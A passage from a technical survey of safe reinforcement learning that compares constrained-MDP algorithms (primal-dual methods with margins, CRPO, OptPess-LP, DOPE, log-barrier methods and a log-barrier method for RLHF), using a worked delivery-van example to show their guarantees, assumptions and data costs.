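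The theorem guarantees zero violation for the signed average over all iterates, meaning that the average expected cost of the K policies is at most d. Individual policies, including the last, can still exceed d, and the sequence that alternates between 30 and 20 would satisfy the theorem. For the guarantee to apply to what it deploys, a company would have to run a mixture of all K policies.

The margin reduces reward, and a mixture of two policies gives a bound on the loss. If the company runs its best policy on 90% of shifts and a policy with a slack of 20 on the rest, the mixture has a slack of at least 2. A margin of 2 therefore loses at most a tenth of the difference in reward between the two policies. If the safest policy available had a slack of only 4, the same margin could lose half of the difference. In general, the loss is at most proportional to the margin divided by the available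 slack, as in the bound that Bai and colleagues prove.

Their proof extends to policies too complex to store in a table, but its assumptions are demanding. Some policy must satisfy the constraints with slack, the multiplier must stay bounded, and the policy class must be rich enough to approximate any behaviour. The formula for κ also contains the optimal multipliers and the approximation error of the policy class, which a designer would not normally know. The paper's one experiment used a random problem with 10 situations and 5 actions, and set κ to 0.5. The violation fell below zero with this margin and remained positive without it, while reward was similar in both cases.

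### A margin that shrinks during training

Under strong violation, slack at one update cannot offset an excess at another, so the margin has to exceed the error at every update, not just cancel the average excess. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, February 2026) combines such a margin with the friction terms of Müller and colleagues. The margin starts large, when the algorithm has little data, and shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor, where t is the number of episodes.

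The exponent comes from the error it has to cover. At each episode the excess is at most the error minus the margin, or zero if that is negative. The error from estimating the environment shrinks at about t^(−1/6), so a margin that shrinks faster would eventually stop covering it. But the loss of reward includes the margin itself, multiplied by a factor that grows as the available slack gets smaller. Adding up these losses gives the price of safety:

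| Method | Strong violation | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √T | √T |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | T^0.93 | T^0.93 |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | nearly constant | T^(5/6) |

T is the number of episodes, and the table omits constants and logarithms. "Nearly constant" means that strong violation grows only logarithmically, so almost all of it occurs early in training. Unlike the augmented Lagrangian, the method does not need to know a safe policy, but it does need the largest available slack as an input, and it applies only to tabular problems.

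The paper's experiments use 20 situations, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and 80,000 episodes. With those numbers, the theorem's formula gives a margin of at least about 4,900 at the final episode. The total that the constraint limits can never exceed 5, so no policy can satisfy a constraint tightened by that much. The margin would become small enough for the main argument only after about 10^27 episodes, and the "constant" in the bound includes the worst possible violation in every episode before that.

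Zuo and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by 0.00001 in their experiments, which leaves a sensible margin of about 0.05 at the end of training. With this margin, their method kept violations near zero while the ordinary loop and a recent competing method oscillated, though in the setting with a fixed limit its reward was slightly lower than the competing method's. These results are decent evidence that a small, shrinking margin works well together with damping, but they do not support the theorem's bound, which does not cover the scaled-down margin.

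They also prove that after enough updates the current policy's constraint violation is exactly zero. The proof assumes that the environment is known, so it does not account for estimation error.

### Switching without a multiplier

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) avoids the lag by dropping the multiplier. At each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most d plus a tolerance, it takes a step that improves reward; otherwise it takes a step that reduces cost. It switches as soon as the estimate crosses that threshold, without waiting for a multiplier to adjust.

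The tolerance loosens the limit, whereas a safety margin would tighten it. The proof needs the tolerance to ensure that either enough iterates pass the test or those that pass are at least as good as the best feasible policy. The algorithm ends by returning one of the passing iterates at random. That policy's true cost exceeds d by at most the tolerance plus the estimation error. By the theorem, both shrink as 1/√T in small problems, where T is the number of updates, provided that each policy evaluation also takes longer as T grows.

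This guarantee explicitly includes the estimation error, but with a fixed batch the error does not shrink. Xu and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5 in their experiments. With 30 shifts per estimate and that tolerance, a van policy with a true cost of 30 would pass about 27% of the time, compared with 25% without it. The noise matters much more than the tolerance does, and it favours policies with lucky batches.

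For neural networks, the bound has another term that shrinks slowly, as one over the eighth root of the network's width. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a width of one million, this term is about 18,000, ignoring constants, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. In experiments with 10 seeds on two simple balancing and swinging tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the method tracked the limits almost exactly, while primal-dual training over- or under-corrected.

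### Aiming for the limit itself

Tracking the limit exactly is good for reward. If every policy that maximizes reward alone is infeasible, the best feasible policy has a cost of exactly d. Otherwise the company could increase reward by mixing in a few shifts of a reward-maximizing policy and still stay within the limit.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) turns this observation into an algorithm. Each update has two parts. The first improves reward in a direction that, to a first approximation, leaves the cost unchanged. The second moves the cost towards the limit from above or below, with a strength proportional to the gap. If the estimated cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the second part raises the cost.

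They prove that the gap converges to zero if the algorithm has the exact gap and exact gradients, the cost gradient never vanishes, and the step sizes shrink suitably. The policy can still violate the constraint at every step along the way. For example, if the cost limit is 25, costs of 27, 26, 25.5 and so on converge to it but always exceed it.

Fan and colleagues' program estimates the gap from a cost critic and a correction based on the latest batch. The correction cancels an error that is the same in every situation, but not one that varies between situations. They call the estimator a heuristic and claim no guarantee for the program. They tested it on a single navigation task, where it earned more reward than CRPO and one other method and stayed closer to the limit. Their main measure is the absolute distance between cost and limit, so with a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 30 scores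 the same as one with a cost of 20.

Noise is a particular problem for a method with this target. Suppose each update corrects half of the measured gap, and the measurement has the usual error of 7.3 minutes. The true cost scatters around 25 with a standard deviation of about 4.2. Half of the iterates are infeasible, and strong violation grows by about 1.7 minutes per update. Correcting only a tenth of the gap reduces the scatter to about 1.7 minutes, but half of the iterates are still infeasible and real excesses take longer to correct. To make 95% of the iterates feasible with the faster correction, the company would have to aim for a cost of about 18 instead of 25, giving up the extra reward that was the reason for seeking the limit.

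The standard Lagrangian guarantee is that the expected cost, averaged over all training iterates, approaches the cost limit, provided the cost estimates are right on average. Any individual policy, including the last one, may still violate the constraint.

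## Small decision problems with a known safe starting policy

Lagrangian methods usually run some infeasible policies while they search for the right penalty on cost. An algorithm can avoid this if the problem is small enough to list every situation in a table and the designer already has a safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with a probability the designer chooses, every policy that an algorithm called OptPess-LP runs while learning has a true expected cost within the limit. Unlike CPO's theorem, the proof allows for estimation noise.

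Suppose the delivery company reduces its problem to 10 situations, 3 actions and 8 one-hour steps per shift. The cost of each hour is the fraction of that hour the van spends blocking a cycle lane, so the limit of 25 minutes becomes about 0.42 hours. The company also has a cautious policy, perhaps the one its human drivers have followed for years, with an expected cost of 18 minutes. The policy's slack is therefore 7 minutes, or about 0.117 hours.

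### Planning one shift

Before each shift, OptPess-LP makes a new plan from the records of all earlier shifts:

1. For every situation, action and hour, it counts how often a van has taken that action there (N) and how often each next situation followed. The proportions are its estimated transition probabilities. It also averages the recorded costs and rewards.
2. It computes a confidence radius β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). S, A and H are the numbers of situations, actions and steps, K is the planned number of episodes, and δ is the accepted chance of failure.
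3. It raises every estimated cost by (1 + HS)β, which is 81β in the example. Rarely tried actions therefore look expensive.
4. It raises every estimated reward by a larger multiple of β, which encourages the software to try unfamiliar actions when the raised costs permit.
5. It finds the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose total raised cost is within the limit. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The variables are the probabilities of being in each situation at each hour and taking each action (240 of them here), and the expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these.
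6. If the safe policy's own raised cost is at least halfway from its known cost to the limit (21.5 minutes here), the algorithm skips the linear program and runs the safe policy.

At the start there are no data, so every radius is large and the algorithm runs the safe policy. The data from those shifts eventually bring the safe policy's raised cost below 21.5. Policies that depart from it only occasionally then pass the test too, and their data allow larger departures.

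### Why the true cost stays within the limit

If every estimate is within its radius of the truth, step 3 makes the raised cost of any policy at least as high as its true cost, so a policy with a raised cost of at most 25 minutes also has a true cost of at most 25 minutes. The β term covers the error in the average cost of an action, and the HSβ term covers errors in the transition probabilities. There are S possible next situations, each probability may be wrong by up to β, and the future cost from any situation is at most H, so these errors can understate the cost by at most HSβ per step.

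This inequality holds for all policies at once, so it holds for the one the linear program selects, even if chance made that policy's cost estimates too low. The optimizer's curse therefore does not invalidate the inequality.

The union bound also adds much less to the margin here than it did for the company's 30-shift averages, where covering 1,000 updates took a margin of 28 minutes. Those averages used only fresh shifts, so the error never shrank. OptPess-LP pools all its data, and K appears only inside a logarithm, so planning for a million shifts instead of a thousand widens each radius by only about 16%.

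### What the company has to know in advance

The table must contain every situation that affects what happens next. If cyclists behave differently in the rain and the table has no entry for rain, the estimated probabilities mix two environments, and the confidence radii do not cover the resulting error.

Each shift must also start from the same distribution of situations, the transition probabilities must not change between shifts, and the noise in recorded costs must average zero whatever happened before. A new bike lane would make the old counts misleading, and OptPess-LP has no way to discard them.

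The hardest condition to meet is having a safe starting policy. The company must also know the policy's slack, although an upper bound on its cost is enough. If the cost per shift has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, records of 10,000 past shifts would give the average cost to within about 0.8 minutes with 95% confidence. An established policy can therefore meet this condition if the circumstances in which it is used have not changed.

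The algorithm assumes without checking that the cautious policy is safe. If that policy's true cost is 30 minutes, its raised cost will almost certainly never fall below 21.5, so the company will run an infeasible policy on every shift. If the true cost is 22, the policy is safe, but the algorithm will never run any other.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also give an algorithm for designers who know that some policy achieves a certain safe cost, but not which one. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and a shrinking safety margin. Its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it in this total, and early episodes can be unsafe.

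### How slack affects learning

For OptPess-LP, Liu, Zhou and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total reward lost relative to the best feasible policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

H³√(S³AK) / slack + H⁵S³A / min(slack, slack²)

The first term grows as √K and doubles when the slack is halved. The second term accounts for the episodes spent on the safe policy and does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors. When the slack is below 1, as in the example, halving it quadruples the second term.

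The proof shows where the dependence on slack comes from. The best feasible policy often has a true cost of exactly 25, so its raised cost is above 25 and it is infeasible in the linear program. A mixture of that policy and the safe policy can still be feasible. If the added terms raise the best policy's cost by 7 minutes and the safe policy has a slack of 7, the proof guarantees that some mixture using the best policy on at least a third of shifts is feasible. With a slack of 20, that share rises to 59%.

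The reward bonus in step 4 has to make up for the reward that such a mixture loses, so it also depends on the slack. The bonus is 1 + 4H/slack times the amount added to the cost, or about 275 times with a slack of 7 minutes. When the algorithm first stops relying on the safe policy, the bonuses along that policy's usual route can add up to about twice the largest possible reward, so the algorithm is mostly exploring at that stage.

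The number of shifts that must be driven under the safe policy is the larger practical problem. In the easiest case, this policy always follows the same route and performs the same action at each hour. Its raised cost falls below 21.5 minutes only if the added terms total less than 3.5 minutes over the shift. In a plan for 10 billion shifts with δ at 0.05, this takes about 4.5 billion shifts under the safe policy. If the policy had a slack of 20 minutes, about 550 million would be enough, but a fleet of 1,000 vans would need some 1,500 years to drive them. So even for ten situations, the theorem's constants rule out learning on real vans.

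Earlier algorithms that allow violations have bounds of about H²√(S³AK) on both regret and total violation. Removing the violations multiplies the main term of the regret bound by H/slack, about 69 in the example. These are upper bounds from particular proofs, so avoiding violations could require a smaller increase in regret.

### DOPE: more optimism, less waiting

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP for their paper *DOPE* and called its performance "singularly bad". It was so cautious about cost that it kept running the safe policy for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the raised costs and the optimism about reward, and adds optimism about the environment by choosing the policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities within their confidence intervals.

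That choice could make an unsafe plan look safe, because favourable probabilities may also lower the predicted cost. DOPE prevents this with a cost penalty, which requires a plan's predicted cost to be below the limit by at least the most it could fall below the true cost. All of DOPE's policies are then safe with probability at least 1 − 5δ.

DOPE runs the safe policy for a fixed number of episodes proportional to S²AH⁴/slack². When the slack is below 1, the corresponding bound for OptPess-LP has S³ instead of S². DOPE's main regret term is also smaller by a factor of √S.

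Bura and colleagues tested both algorithms on two small simulated problems, averaging over 20 runs. The first has three situations arranged in a circle, where the program can move on or stay put, and staying incurs a cost. In the second, a wireless base station fills a media buffer of up to 20 packets and may use its fast service for an average of at most five steps out of ten. They measured violations by each policy's true expected cost, which can be calculated exactly in problems this small. The results therefore don't have the noise that complicates the Safety Gym figures.

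DOPE and OptPess-LP had no constraint violations in either problem, while an optimistic algorithm without the cost penalty had many. DOPE also lost much less reward than OptPess-LP, which had not explored enough by the end of the media-streaming runs. Starting from a less cautious safe policy reduced DOPE's reward loss, but not by much.

DOPE's advantage may come partly from its confidence intervals for transition probabilities, not only from double optimism. These intervals are narrower when an outcome is nearly certain, and the researchers ran each algorithm with its original intervals. In the circle problem every transition is certain, so DOPE's transition penalty shrinks as 1/N, while the corresponding penalty in OptPess-LP shrinks only as 1/√N. Running OptPess-LP with DOPE's intervals would separate the two effects.

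The experiments also made the safe policy easy to obtain. Bura and colleagues calculated it by solving the true problem with a limit five times stricter, which requires the model that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Even with the large slack this stricter limit creates, the formula for DOPE's waiting period gives about 4,000 episodes for the circle and 550,000 for the media buffer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

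### The price of exact feasibility

The regret bounds do not show whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) answers this question for a simpler task. The learner must return one policy whose reward is within ε of the best feasible policy's. It has a simulator that produces a random next situation for any situation and action it chooses, and trying unsafe actions in the simulator does no harm.

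Apart from constants and logarithms, the required number of samples is

- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the policy may exceed the limit by ε
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all

Here γ is the discount factor and ζ is the largest slack of any policy. The regret bounds instead use the slack of the known safe policy, which may be smaller. Learning with a constraint that may be exceeded by a small ε takes essentially no more samples than learning without any constraint.

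Allowing no constraint violation multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). When γ is 0.99, the largest possible discounted cost is 100, and a ζ of 10 makes this factor 100. For 10 situations, 3 actions and an ε of 1, the formulas then give 3 billion samples, compared with 30 million if a small violation is allowed. If ζ is 1, the factor rises to 10,000.

The increase arises because the learner must estimate the cost more precisely. A small error can make the best policy look infeasible, which forces the learner to use a safer one. If ζ is 10 and the learner mixes in enough of the safest policy to reduce the cost by 0.1, it loses up to 1% of the reward range, or 1 point out of 100. To keep the loss within 1 point, it must therefore estimate the cost to within about 0.1 instead of 1. Reducing the error tenfold requires 100 times as many samples.

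Vaswani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that reliably returns a feasible and nearly optimal policy needs as many samples as theirs, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They construct a family of problems that differ only in one transition probability, which determines the best feasible policy, so an algorithm needs enough samples to distinguish them. Easier problems may need fewer samples.

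The large data requirement comes from demanding both exact feasibility and nearly optimal reward. The company could instead tighten its limit by 1 and run the version that needs fewer samples, whose policy may exceed the tightened limit by 1 but would stay within the original. With ζ at 10, this gives a feasible policy from about 30 million samples. Its reward may be up to 11 points below the best: 1 from the algorithm's error and up to 10 from the tighter limit. For many purposes, that loss is probably preferable to collecting 100 times as much data.

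*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/(ε²ζ²) dependence when the constraint concerns the long-run average per step. When small violations are allowed, the upper bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show that a learner without a simulator needs no more data than this. Their formulas have the same form, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). But their algorithm collects its data under policies whose costs it deliberately underestimates, and it guarantees exact feasibility only for the mixture policy it returns at the end. It therefore could not replace OptPess-LP for a company that learns on real streets.

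### Problems too large for a table

The linear program in OptPess-LP grows with the number of situations, so it is impractical for large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table with a linear model. A known list of d features describes each situation and action, and the probability of every next situation is a weighted sum of those features. The regret bound and computing time then don't depend on the number of situations.

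Their algorithm scores each action by its optimistic reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm uses binary search to find a small λ for which the policy passes the pessimistic test. If the policy fails even at the largest permitted λ, the algorithm runs the safe policy.

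The guarantee still covers every episode and requires a known safe policy. The policy's slack must also be known, although the algorithm can estimate it by running the policy. Episodes must still restart in the same way, and the environment must not change. The guarantee now also requires the linear model to be correct, because the confidence bounds do not cover errors in the model's form.

The waiting period also remains. The bound on the number of episodes that use the safe policy is proportional to d³H⁴/slack². With 20 features (d) and the van example's 8 steps (H) and 7 minutes of slack, the bound is about 2.4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

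Some of this lost reward is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for one-step problems showing that any algorithm that is safe in every round must lose reward on the order of the larger of 1/slack² and √(AK). For every safe algorithm they list, the bound on lost reward also multiplies √K by 1/slack. They leave open whether this factor is necessary.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, extend safety in every episode to continuous situations, such as a car's position and speed. Their algorithm, SOOPER, can hand over to the safe policy in the middle of an episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If a van has blocked the lane for 15 minutes and this estimate is 8, the total is 23 and the van may go ahead. If the estimate is 12, the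 safe policy takes over. (The theorem discounts later costs, which this example ignores.)

SOOPER makes its estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its model of the environment is uncertain, so it doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model. It learns new policies inside the model, where unsafe attempts do no harm. Simulated episodes end whenever the safe policy would take over, so SOOPER learns to avoid triggering that policy when it can safely get more reward without it.

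The proof requires more prior knowledge than one for the tabular case. The designer must know how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change between nearby situations, and must have a bound on the complexity of the dynamics. The model's uncertainty intervals must contain the true values everywhere with high probability. The safe policy's cost must also be no higher than the best feasible policy's from every situation, not just the starting one, because the safe policy may have to take over anywhere.

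In the experiments, the model is an ensemble of neural networks, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. The theorem does not cover this version unless the ensemble's intervals happen to be valid. Even so, the highest cost that Wendl and colleagues recorded during training was within the limit on all five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a simulator with different dynamics. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres, with five seeds. It stayed within the limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy.

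This is encouraging evidence that a mid-episode handover works without billions of trials. It does not validate the theorem's constants, and the measured costs are subject to sampling error because they are averages over a limited number of runs.

OptPess-LP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs during training has a true expected cost within the limit. The guarantee requires a complete table of states, comparable episodes and a starting policy whose expected cost is as far below the limit as its designer claims.

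## Log-barrier methods: keeping every training step feasible

OptPess-LP keeps every policy feasible, but it needs a table of every situation. Log-barrier methods aim for the same guarantee with policies that have adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. They also need a safe starting policy, from which they move through the set of feasible policies in small steps that get shorter near the limit.

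### A price that depends on the slack

A log-barrier method trains the policy to maximize

J_R(π) + η ln(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm of the slack falls to minus infinity as the slack shrinks to zero, so a policy at the limit can never be the best one. The barrier parameter η sets the weight of the second term.

The slope of this objective is the slope of the reward minus η/slack times the slope of the cost. The ratio η/slack therefore acts as a Lagrange multiplier, measured in parcels per blocked minute. If η is 2, the multiplier is 0.29 at a slack of 7 minutes, 1 at 2 minutes and 4 at half a minute. It depends only on the current slack and not on accumulated past excesses, which make ordinary multipliers oscillate.

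In the earlier van example, a penalty of one parcel per minute kept the cost constant. So with η at 2, the policy settles at a slack of 2 minutes, or a cost of 23 minutes, and the company delivers about two fewer parcels per shift. A smaller η brings the policy closer to the limit and loses less reward, but makes the method more sensitive to noise.

### Why errors matter more near the limit

The log barrier weights the constraint by η/slack, and the company can only estimate the slack. With η = 2 and a true slack of 7 minutes, an error of up to one minute gives a weight between 0.25 and 0.33. At a true slack of 2 minutes, the same error gives a weight between 0.67 and 2. A small error changes the weight by about η/slack² times the error, so halving the slack quadruples the effect of the same error.

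Larger errors are worse because they can make the estimated slack negative. With 30 shifts, the standard error is 7.3 minutes, so a policy with a true slack of 2 minutes has a negative estimate in about 39% of batches. The penalty for blocking the lane then becomes negative too, which means the algorithm is rewarded for blocking it.

In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) analyze this effect for LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), which they describe as very sensitive to noise in the measured constraint values. In their experiments, they replace any slack estimate that is too small or negative with a small positive number, which at least keeps the constraint's weight from changing sign.

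### Using at most half the slack

The barrier pushes the policy away from the limit, but a long step could still jump over it. LB-SGD prevents this with a rule for the length of each step. The rule uses two numbers: the rate b at which the cost changes in the chosen direction, and a bound M on how fast that rate itself can change. A step of length u then raises the cost by at most bu + Mu²/2. The rule is

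u ≤ slack / (√(M × slack) + 2b)

and a little algebra shows that such a step never uses more than half the slack. Suppose b is 2 and M is 1. With a slack of 4 minutes, the longest permitted step is 0.67, which raises the cost by at most 1.56 minutes. With a slack of 1, the longest step is 0.2 and the cost rises by at most 0.42. The slack can halve again and again without ever reaching zero.

With noisy data, LB-SGD applies this rule using a lower confidence bound on the slack and an upper confidence bound on the rate b. If the lower bound is zero or negative, the rule permits no step, so noise tends to stop training before it makes a policy unsafe.

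That can happen at the start. To cover 1,000 updates with 95% confidence, the van company needed a margin of 28 minutes on its 30-shift averages. Its cautious policy has a slack of 7 minutes, so the lower bound on the slack is about −21 minutes and the company could never leave that policy. It would need about 2,000 shifts per update to show that a slack of 7 minutes is at least 3.5, and about 97,000 to show that a slack of 1 minute is at least 0.5.

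### LB-SGD: what it assumes and where it ran

The safety theorem for LB-SGD guarantees that, with a probability the designer chooses, every policy the algorithm tries is feasible. In the proof, each step is safe if its confidence bounds hold, and a union bound over all constraints and steps limits the probability that any of these bounds fails.

The designer must supply a starting point with known slack, the bound M for every constraint, and bounds on the size of the noise. Usmanova and colleagues note that nobody could guarantee safety without any assumptions about the constraints.

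If the slack kept halving, the steps would shrink with it and training would stall. The convergence proof therefore also assumes that, near the limit, some direction always increases every small slack at once. Suppose the company also limits the time vans spend at bus stops, and the only way to block cycle lanes less is to block bus stops more. If both slacks are small, no such direction exists. Usmanova and colleagues treat this condition as automatic when there is only one constraint, but even then the cost must have a clear slope near the limit.

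Safety makes learning slower. For general problems, LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ measurements to find a point that no small change improves by much, where ε is the permitted error. A lower bound for the same task without constraints is on the order of 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 128 for LB-SGD, compared with 16 for the lower bound.

Usmanova and colleagues also applied LB-SGD to Safety Gym, using a policy with about 588,400 parameters that takes images from the robot's camera as input. They first trained each of three robots to reach a large goal area, then used the resulting policy as the safe starting point for a task with a smaller goal. They report that LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit after the switch for all three robots, over five seeds. An augmented Lagrangian method had to relearn its multiplier, and its cost rose rapidly, but LB-SGD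 ended with slightly less reward.

The paper acknowledges a gap between this experiment and the theorem. The theorem requires unbiased cost measurements, but the program estimated costs with a learned model of the environment, which could bias them. The result supports the barrier and the cautious steps as a practical technique. It also shows one way to get a safe starting policy, though this requires training that policy on the easier task first.

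### From any stopping point to the best policy

A point where no small change helps may still be far from the best policy. For CMDPs, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove the stronger result that LB-SGD's last iterate is close to the best feasible policy, and that every iterate is feasible with high probability. The algorithm learns from ordinary episodes and doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state.

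The stronger result requires two conditions on the policy's parameters. First, any parameter change that affects the policy at all must affect it by some minimum amount. Second, the parameters must be able to express the improvements that the best policy would call for. Any improvements they cannot express leave a permanent error in the result.

The proof includes explicit bounds on estimation noise. With n episodes, the estimate of a policy's discounted total is within

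√2 / ((1 − γ)√n) × √ln(2/δ)

of its average value with probability 1 − δ, plus a small error from cutting episodes short. At a discount factor of 0.99, 95% confidence of being within 1 takes about 74,000 episodes, and being within 0.1 takes about 7.4 million.

The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples in total. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with the primal-dual method of Bai and colleagues, which needs 1/ε⁴ but guarantees only that the average over all iterates is feasible. By these bounds, making each policy safe, rather than only the average, takes 1/ε² times as much data, or 100 times as much if ε is 0.1, ignoring constants. Both sample counts are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller.

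### Learning the slack from yes-or-no answers

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on human judgments and is a standard way to make language models more helpful. The task is to increase helpfulness while keeping an expected harmlessness score above a threshold, so the slack is the expected score minus the threshold.

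Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), receives only yes-or-no answers, never scores. An evaluator either judges whether a single response is harmless enough or compares two responses for helpfulness or harmlessness.

The algorithm turns answers into numbers by assuming a known link function, which relates a response's score to the chance that an evaluator says yes. The usual choice is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the response's score minus the threshold. If 40 of 64 evaluators say yes, the estimate of x is ln(40/24), or about 0.51. The algorithm averages these estimates over many responses to estimate the slack.

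The slopes are harder to estimate. A "zeroth-order" algorithm has no formula for the gradient, so it estimates the slopes from values alone. It shifts all the parameters by a small distance μ in a random direction, and evaluators compare a response from the shifted policy with one from the current policy. The algorithm then multiplies the estimated difference by the number of parameters divided by μ, and averages over many random directions. With 18 parameters and a μ of 0.5, that factor is 36, and it multiplies the noise as well as the difference.

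Two design choices reduce that noise. First, the two responses in a pair use the same random numbers, so they are identical up to the first word fragment at which the two policies choose differently. Many pairs therefore show no difference, which is correct for nearly identical policies. Second, each pair gets its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all pairs in an update, which gives a correct gradient on average over many updates but may be very wrong in any single one.

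Chen and colleagues require the shifted policies to be feasible as well as the iterates, because people read the responses that the shifted policies produce. Ni and Kamgarpour's definition of safe exploration covers only the iterates.

### Bounds, step size and theorem

At each update, ZO-LBPG does the following:

1. It estimates the slack of each constraint and subtracts a width w_c. This lower confidence bound replaces the slack in the barrier's price, so errors make the price too high more often than too low.
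2. It estimates the slopes of helpfulness and of each harmlessness score, and combines them into one direction.
3. It estimates how fast each slack changes in that direction and adds a width w_g, which gives an upper confidence bound.
4. It takes the longest step that satisfies the half-slack rule, unless a second rule, which makes sure that the barrier objective improves, requires a shorter one.

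With m constraints, each update uses 2m + 1 estimates. By the union bound, all of them are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ for a single update and at least 1 − Tδ over T updates. If all the estimates are accurate over the T updates, every iterate has a slack of at least cη in every constraint, and every trial policy has a slack of at least cη/2. The constant c depends on the problem and is at most 1/12.

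The floor cη exists because the barrier's weight on a constraint grows so large near the limit that the barrier outweighs the reward. With one constraint, a small slack then stops shrinking. When there are several, one slack may shrink while another grows, and the proof can show only that the product of the small slacks doesn't fall. The guaranteed floor for each slack therefore drops quickly as constraints are added. At best, c is about 0.083 for one constraint, 0.0012 for two and 0.0000095 for three.

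Near the limit, the slack must be estimated much more accurately than the slopes. The barrier multiplies an error in a slope by η/slack, which stays constant as η shrinks if the slack is proportional to η. An error in the slack changes this multiplier by η/slack² times the error, and η/slack² doubles when η is halved. The final precision must also double, so halving η requires a slope estimate that is twice as accurate but a slack estimate that is four times as accurate, which takes 16 times as many responses.

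Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ responses in total, where d is now the number of parameters. They point out that the leading term doesn't depend on d, but that term dominates only when ε is very small. With 8 parameters, and ignoring constants, d³/ε⁵ is larger whenever ε is above 0.002. With a million parameters, d³ is 10¹⁸, so the method as it stands suits only policies with very few adjustable parameters.

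### The synthetic experiment

The first test uses an 18-parameter policy on a randomly generated problem with six situations, three actions and three constraints. Training starts from a policy that picks actions at random, which is feasible with slacks of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The low-noise runs use 2,048 trajectories per update to estimate the slacks and 64 simulated evaluators per question. The high-noise runs use 512 trajectories and 8 evaluators. Each noise level has ten seeds, and each run has 2,000 updates.

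The baseline, ZPGPD-HF, is a primal-dual method that learns from the same kind of feedback and comes with a guarantee about the average iterate.

| Noise | Method | Infeasible iterates | Lowest slack of an iterate | Lowest slack of a trial policy | Final reward below the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| Low | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
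| High | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| High | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

All of ZO-LBPG's 40,000 iterates and more than 25 million trial policies were feasible, but the loss in reward was large. The random starting policy earns 3.87 and the best feasible policy earns 5.31. ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of the gap between these with low noise and 35% with high noise. The primal-dual method closed about 94% and 87%, partly with policies that exceeded the limit.

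ZO-LBPG's iterates stayed further from the limit when there was more noise, as the confidence bounds are meant to ensure. Noise hardly changed how often the primal-dual method's iterates were infeasible. When Chen and colleagues gave that method the paired responses too, its share of infeasible iterates fell only from 66.6% to 64.1%. Its violations came mainly from the oscillating multiplier, so better estimates would not have removed them.

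The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline. Chen and colleagues tried four settings for it, under which 33% to 83% of iterates were infeasible, and kept the one whose average slack was closest to zero. That choice suits a method whose guarantee concerns the average, but a company that cared about individual iterates would tighten the limit. In the low-noise runs, a safety margin of 0.12 would have covered the worst iterate if the swings had stayed the same size. A primal-dual run with such a margin would show how much of ZO-LBPG's lost reward is necessary for safety.

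### A language model with eight adjustable parameters

For the second test, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about three billion parameters. They froze the model and trained only eight parameters of a small add-on, which they built from examples of safe and unsafe responses so that its parameters would shift the model's behaviour in relevant directions. Reward and cost models from earlier work on Safe RLHF scored the responses. Chen and colleagues used those scores to simulate 256 evaluators per question, with no human participants.

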